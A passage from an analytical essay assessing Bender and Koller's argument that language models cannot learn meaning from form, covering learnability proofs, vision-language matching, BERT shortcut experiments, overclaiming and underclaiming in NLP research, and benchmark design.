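This method fails when values depend on context, as they do for variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues prove that in some such cases every method fails. They construct a family of languages based on Python, each with a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and an expression, leq(), that equals True exactly when n < m. Suppose m is infinite. The learner asks about finitely many values of n, the largest being N, and the oracle confirms each time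 that leq() equals True. It would have given the same answers if m had been N + 1. The learner therefore builds the same representations for both languages, but leq() has a different value in each for every n above N, so the learner must be wrong about one of them.

Merrill and colleagues present this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, though they make clear that they have proved nothing about natural language. But the difficulty isn't specific to text. A learner who could run the programs would be no better off, because each run shows only whether one value of n is below m. Infinitely many possibilities fit any finite set of observations, which is a problem for every learner, including a child who can see the dog her parents are talking about. The proof also allows no mistakes and sets no limit on n. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that with a limit, the learner could find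 m in very few questions by repeatedly halving the range. The positive result has a weakness too, because real writers, unlike the oracle, make mistakes, tell lies and leave out what is obvious.

### Matching words to photos without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, came close to carrying out the photo thought experiment. They used image models and language models to try to match categories of photos to words without any known pairs. Their method relies on both kinds of model representing similar things similarly. For example, language models represent "cat" as closer to "dog" than to "airplane", and image models do the same with photos of them.

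For each category, they averaged the image model's representations of the photos and the language model's representations of short descriptions. Let X_ij be the similarity between photo categories i and j, and Y_ij the similarity between word categories i and j. They then looked for the pairing π that minimises

Σ_ij l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j)),

where l measures how far two similarities differ. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. Most models did better than the 10% that random pairing would give, and the best combination got all ten right. Its image model, DINOv2, had trained without labels or captions. This matters because some of the other image models, such as CLIP, had learned from images paired with text.

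Even so, the researchers had used labels to sort the photos into categories before the matching began. In a harder experiment, a program sorted unlabelled photos into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten words. The best combination labelled 51.1% of the photos correctly, against 10% by chance. Larger sets of categories were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues got accurate matches for some sets of up to about 40, but they had used the true pairing to select sets on which the image and language models agreed. Some ideas, such as freedom of speech, have no obvious picture. The method also can't tell two categories apart if they have the same pattern of similarities.

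Bender and Koller were therefore wrong to infer that a system can't connect words with photos unless someone has paired them. But choosing among ten nouns is much easier than counting jumping dogs, which also requires understanding verbs and grammar. The method also needs photos, which the octopus didn't have.

### Whether shared structure is enough

Ramidi and Scharp propose giving the octopus a camera. He could compare how his pictures relate to one another with how the islanders' words do, try many ways of matching the two, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. They draw on the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who explains that the two structures should match because words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together in their experience. Someone describing a hiking trip will mention mountains, trails and camping, which also occur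 together on the trip itself. Søgaard concludes that the patterns in text can be enough to establish what words refer to, without anyone specifying which word refers to which thing.

The evidence for shared structure is broad but uneven. Ramidi and Scharp survey comparisons between representations of text, images, sounds and brain activity, and some of the agreements are slight. In one study, the similarities among words in a language model correlated with those in listeners' brain activity at about 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that some of the shared structure may come from the methods researchers use to build the representations. Søgaard's demonstration, which matched a language model to an image model, started from a small number of known pairs, so it is better evidence that meaning can be recovered from text plus a few known pairs than from text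 alone.

Williams accepts that such correspondences exist but argues that they are not enough for representation. They are easy to find: distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog still wouldn't represent asteroids. For Williams, a system represents something only if it uses the correspondence and this use explains its success at its task. The colour map inside a language model may not meet this condition, because the model may depend only on how people use colour words, and that usage happens to mirror the colours.

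What counts as success depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be a false answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still be the best prediction of what people write, so a model trained only to predict text would succeed by giving it. Such a model might still track the real capitals as a way of predicting text, so Williams sees no barrier in principle to its representing the world, though he isn't asking whether it can recover a speaker's intent. To test whether a model tracks the real capitals, he suggests adjusting its internal arrangement of countries and cities in two ways, one bringing it closer to the real capitals and the other closer to the pairs that occur together most often in text, such as Australia and Sydney. Whichever adjustment improved the predictions more would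 indicate what the model relies on, and if either result is possible, the question can't be settled a priori.

Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to this. They altered two language models' internal activity for a city so that it matched the city's true coordinates less closely, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Altering it to match more closely helped only a little. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers on whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text. They also did not test the rival explanation that the models relied on which words occur together. Their results show that the models used something that corresponds to geography, but it could still be a pattern in the text.

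## Overclaiming in research papers and the paper's advice to the field

Bender and Koller also objected to the words researchers used to describe language models. In *BERT* (2018), Google's researchers described one training step as a way to get "a model that understands sentence relationships". Others credited BERT with success at "machine comprehension", or language models with a strong ability to "recall factual knowledge". Bender and Koller argued that these words are "gross overclaims" if they mean what they mean when applied to people, and that researchers who intend them as technical terms should define them.

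The sentence from *BERT* falls somewhere between the two. The paper goes on to describe how the model was trained to predict whether one sentence came straight after another, so readers can see what the researchers did. But just before that, it says that answering questions depends on "understanding the relationship between two sentences", where "understanding" seems to have its ordinary sense. "Machine comprehension" is closer to a technical term, because it names a task in which a system answers questions about a passage. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) points out that "natural language understanding" has been a standard name in the field for decades. Researchers who use such names every day may not notice that they need defining.

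The field still had no agreed definition of understanding in 2022, when Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* All had recently published at least two papers in the field. About half (51%) thought that a text-only model could understand language, given enough data and computing power, and 67% thought so of a model that also had access to something like images or sensor data. Only 36% thought that text-only benchmarks could measure understanding. The survey deliberately gave no definition and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, but no more than 5% called any of these questions ill-posed. The 51% may be somewhat high for the field as a whole, because 61% of respondents in the United States agreed but only 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

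### From papers to headlines

Bender and Koller argue that careless terms in research papers feed hype in the press. For example, a business website said that BERT helped Google's search engine "better understand how human beings communicate", apparently based on a Google blog post about BERT's "ability to understand the intent behind your search". Larger outlets used similar words. In *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (2019), Abril reported that Google was using artificial intelligence that could "better understand natural language". The headline of Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019) went further, though the article also reported Google's admission that language understanding "remains an ongoing challenge". The search engine still returned results about a community called South Nebraska when asked which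 state is south of Nebraska.

In these cases the wording came from a company's publicity, so they are weak evidence that research papers were to blame. Papers may contribute more directly through their titles. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that researchers now often choose titles to attract journalists or Silicon Valley enthusiasts, not professors.

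Cheng and colleagues measured human-like wording on a large scale. They took sentences about a model, system or algorithm, blanked out the mention of it, and had a language model predict which pronoun belonged in the gap. The score of a sentence s is

A(s) = log(P_human(s) / P_non-human(s)),

where the two probabilities are those of pronouns like "he" or "she" and of pronouns like "it". In a random sample of sentences the average was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely. But between 2007 and 2023 the scores rose, both in about 600,000 abstracts from computer science and statistics and in about 55,000 from NLP. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. "Understand" was among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences in the NLP abstracts, but not in the larger collection.

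The measure is crude. It gives a high score to a news sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think", which is the kind of statement Bender and Koller wanted more of. The word "learn" also raises the score, although it is an ordinary technical term in this field. The figures suggest that describing models in human terms became more common, but they don't show whether the increase slowed after Bender and Koller's appeal in 2020.

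News headlines scored higher than the abstracts of the papers they cited. This fits the idea that journalists exaggerate, but gives less support to the idea that they learned to do so from researchers. Cheng and colleagues found no significant rise in the headlines' scores over the years when the abstracts' scores were changing, and headlines about language models did not differ noticeably from the rest. But they had only about 3,000 sentences from the news, so they could have missed a small rise.

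### Two tests of BERT

Bender and Koller rely on two experiments to show that success on a task can mislead. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a task in which a system gets a claim, a reason for it, and two possible linking assumptions. The system has to choose the assumption that makes the argument work. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

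BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious, because the task seems to require knowledge about search engines and monopolies that nobody had given BERT. They found that the word "not" was a clue to many of the answers. It appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and in those items the assumption containing it was correct 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker clues. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claims and reasons needed to follow the argument, it still got 71% right.

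Niven and Kao then balanced the test. For each item they added a copy with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct, so that no word in the assumptions could favour either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". For the BERT they tested, trained on 1,210 examples full of clues, this seems right. The result doesn't show that BERT could never learn to follow arguments from better examples. When they trained it on balanced examples too, it did better than chance, but they attributed this to other patterns in the words.

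McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut usually works. In MNLI, the set of about 393,000 sentence pairs on which they trained their models, it gave the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs where it applied and the wrong one for 261. It fails on a pair like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

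BERT got 84% on MNLI's own test. McCoy and colleagues then wrote 30,000 new pairs. In half of them, the shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gave the wrong answer. BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on three groups of these misleading pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

The researchers mostly blamed the training examples. Other work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information but had not learned from MNLI to use it here. They added 30,000 examples like those in their test, and BERT's score on the test rose to almost 100%. To check that it had not just memorised sentence patterns, they left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training. Of the kinds left out, BERT got all the subject and object swaps right but none of the passive sentences. Its score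 on MNLI's own test barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test could hardly distinguish a model that relied on the shortcut from one that mostly did not.

Both experiments show that BERT's scores were poor evidence of understanding. They provide little evidence about language models in general, because Niven and Kao, and McCoy and colleagues, studied BERT and some simpler systems, all trained on labelled examples for the task. Bender and Koller accept that such labels can carry information beyond form, so the experiments do not test their claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone. If anything, the results are stronger evidence against learning from the labels than against learning from text.

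### Climbing the right hill

Bender and Koller compare research to climbing a hill. Seen from the bottom up, a field is doing well if it keeps solving the tasks it has set itself. To take a top-down view, researchers start from the end goal, such as a system that captures the meaning of English or Thai to a linguist's satisfaction, and ask whether the hill they are climbing leads there. Bender and Koller point out that earlier researchers, who wrote grammars by hand or counted words, also felt they were making steady progress until they ran into problems their methods couldn't solve. The paper then makes five recommendations.

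Bender and Koller's first advice to the field is to be humble towards language and ask top-down questions. Researchers were more doubtful about their methods than they realised. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some problems. But scaled-up methods kept performing best. Bowman, who used to check submissions to a benchmark's leaderboard, told Quanta Magazine that he increasingly saw "old or simple ideas scaled up".

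Bender and Koller accepted that large language models "may well end up being important components" of a full solution. This was sensible, and it describes present systems fairly well, since developers still begin with text prediction and add other kinds of training later. But "components" understates the role of text prediction, because much of the later training adjusts the same network instead of handing its output to a separate module for meaning. The approach that Bender and Koller doubted has produced a lot of progress, whether or not it leads to what they would call understanding. Bender told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that she believed the shift towards using chatbots for everything was "a dead end".

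Bender and Koller next recommend remembering the limits of tasks. When companies pay people online to write questions about a passage, the questions are not ones anybody wanted answered. They add that, as a rule of thumb, if a system's score on such a task is higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, the task probably has statistical artefacts, which are accidental clues to the answer, such as the word "not".

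The rule that a score above human agreement probably reflects artefacts misses both of the paper's own examples. On the argument task, BERT scored below untrained people, who got 80%, and well below trained people, who got 91%. On MNLI it got 84%, compared with 92% for paid online workers in a separate study that McCoy and colleagues cite. The rule can also raise false alarms. Bowman notes that many disagreements between annotators are matters of judgement, so a careful person who departs from the majority gets marked wrong. A system that predicts the majority view could beat that person without using any artefact. Carelessness can lower human scores too. On McCoy and colleagues' new sentences, online workers got 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. And where there is an independent way to check an answer, as in arithmetic, a system can beat people by being right more often. A score above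 human agreement is a good reason to look for artefacts, but it doesn't make them probable on every task.

Bender and Koller also asked the field to value the work of carefully creating new tasks. They praised DROP, whose questions require a system to combine facts from different parts of a paragraph, often with simple arithmetic. DROP remained fairly difficult for models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 81%, compared with about 96% for human experts. But many researchers lost faith in making new benchmarks. Julian Michael recalled in Quanta Magazine that after BERT everyone wanted more and harder benchmarks, and that larger models then caught up with each one. Anna Rogers, then working on evaluation, considered making another but decided that testing GPT-3 amounted to "product testing for free".

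Some researchers made tasks harder by collecting only examples that a particular model got wrong. Bowman objects that a low score on such a test is weak evidence about a model's ability, since any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a collection of its own mistakes.

Bender and Koller's fourth recommendation was to evaluate a system across several tasks, and they called SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of varied language tasks, a good step in this direction. In January 2021, six months after they presented their paper, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE's human baseline. Bender is now more critical of such collections, and writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026) that researchers promoted SuperGLUE's variety of tasks as a stand-in for generality, which led to unsupported claims about general language understanding. The original advice did not commit her to those claims. She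 and Koller had said that a system that captures meaning should do well on many tasks, which doesn't imply that any system that does well captures meaning. But this makes the advice useful mainly for catching failures, and it gives little guidance about what to conclude when a system passes.

Bender and Koller's last recommendation was to analyse successes as carefully as errors. Many researchers did so with BERT, but they struggled to keep up with new models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. Outsiders also had to pay to use GPT-3 and could not inspect it, which made analysis harder. Tom McCoy told Quanta Magazine that anyone investigating what a system can do should choose one whose training data they can examine, but that most of the field does not.

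### Understating what systems can do

These delays led Bowman to argue in 2021 that researchers were also misleading people in the other direction, which he calls underclaiming. In 2017, for example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered passages in a reading test in ways that fooled computers but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point scale. By 2019 a newer model was scoring 69 on the altered passages, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. BERT's failures also went out of date quickly. It did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun questions, but DeBERTa later got 96%.

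One of Bowman's examples concerns Bender and Koller's own paper. Prasetya Utama and colleagues cited it in 2020 for the finding that large models are "simply better in leveraging biased patterns" on many tasks. Bowman objects that the citation presents an argument about what form can teach as a result about how particular models perform. The citation is less odd than he suggests, because Bender and Koller's summary of the two BERT experiments said that the models were "simply more effective at leveraging artifacts in the data". Utama and colleagues' mistake was to extend findings about two tasks to many.

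A better example is a 2021 paper by Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They cited Bender and Koller as showing that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and used this to motivate a new training technique for language models. But they still trained their models only on form, so if the claim is true, the technique can't teach the models meaning.

Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Researchers who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for more powerful ones.

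He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. In their summary of the experiments, Bender and Koller name BERT and explain that researchers built the new data sets to defeat its shortcuts, but they don't mention that stronger models of the same kind, such as RoBERTa, had already appeared. They are less careful when they extend GPT-2's failures at arithmetic to every pure language model.
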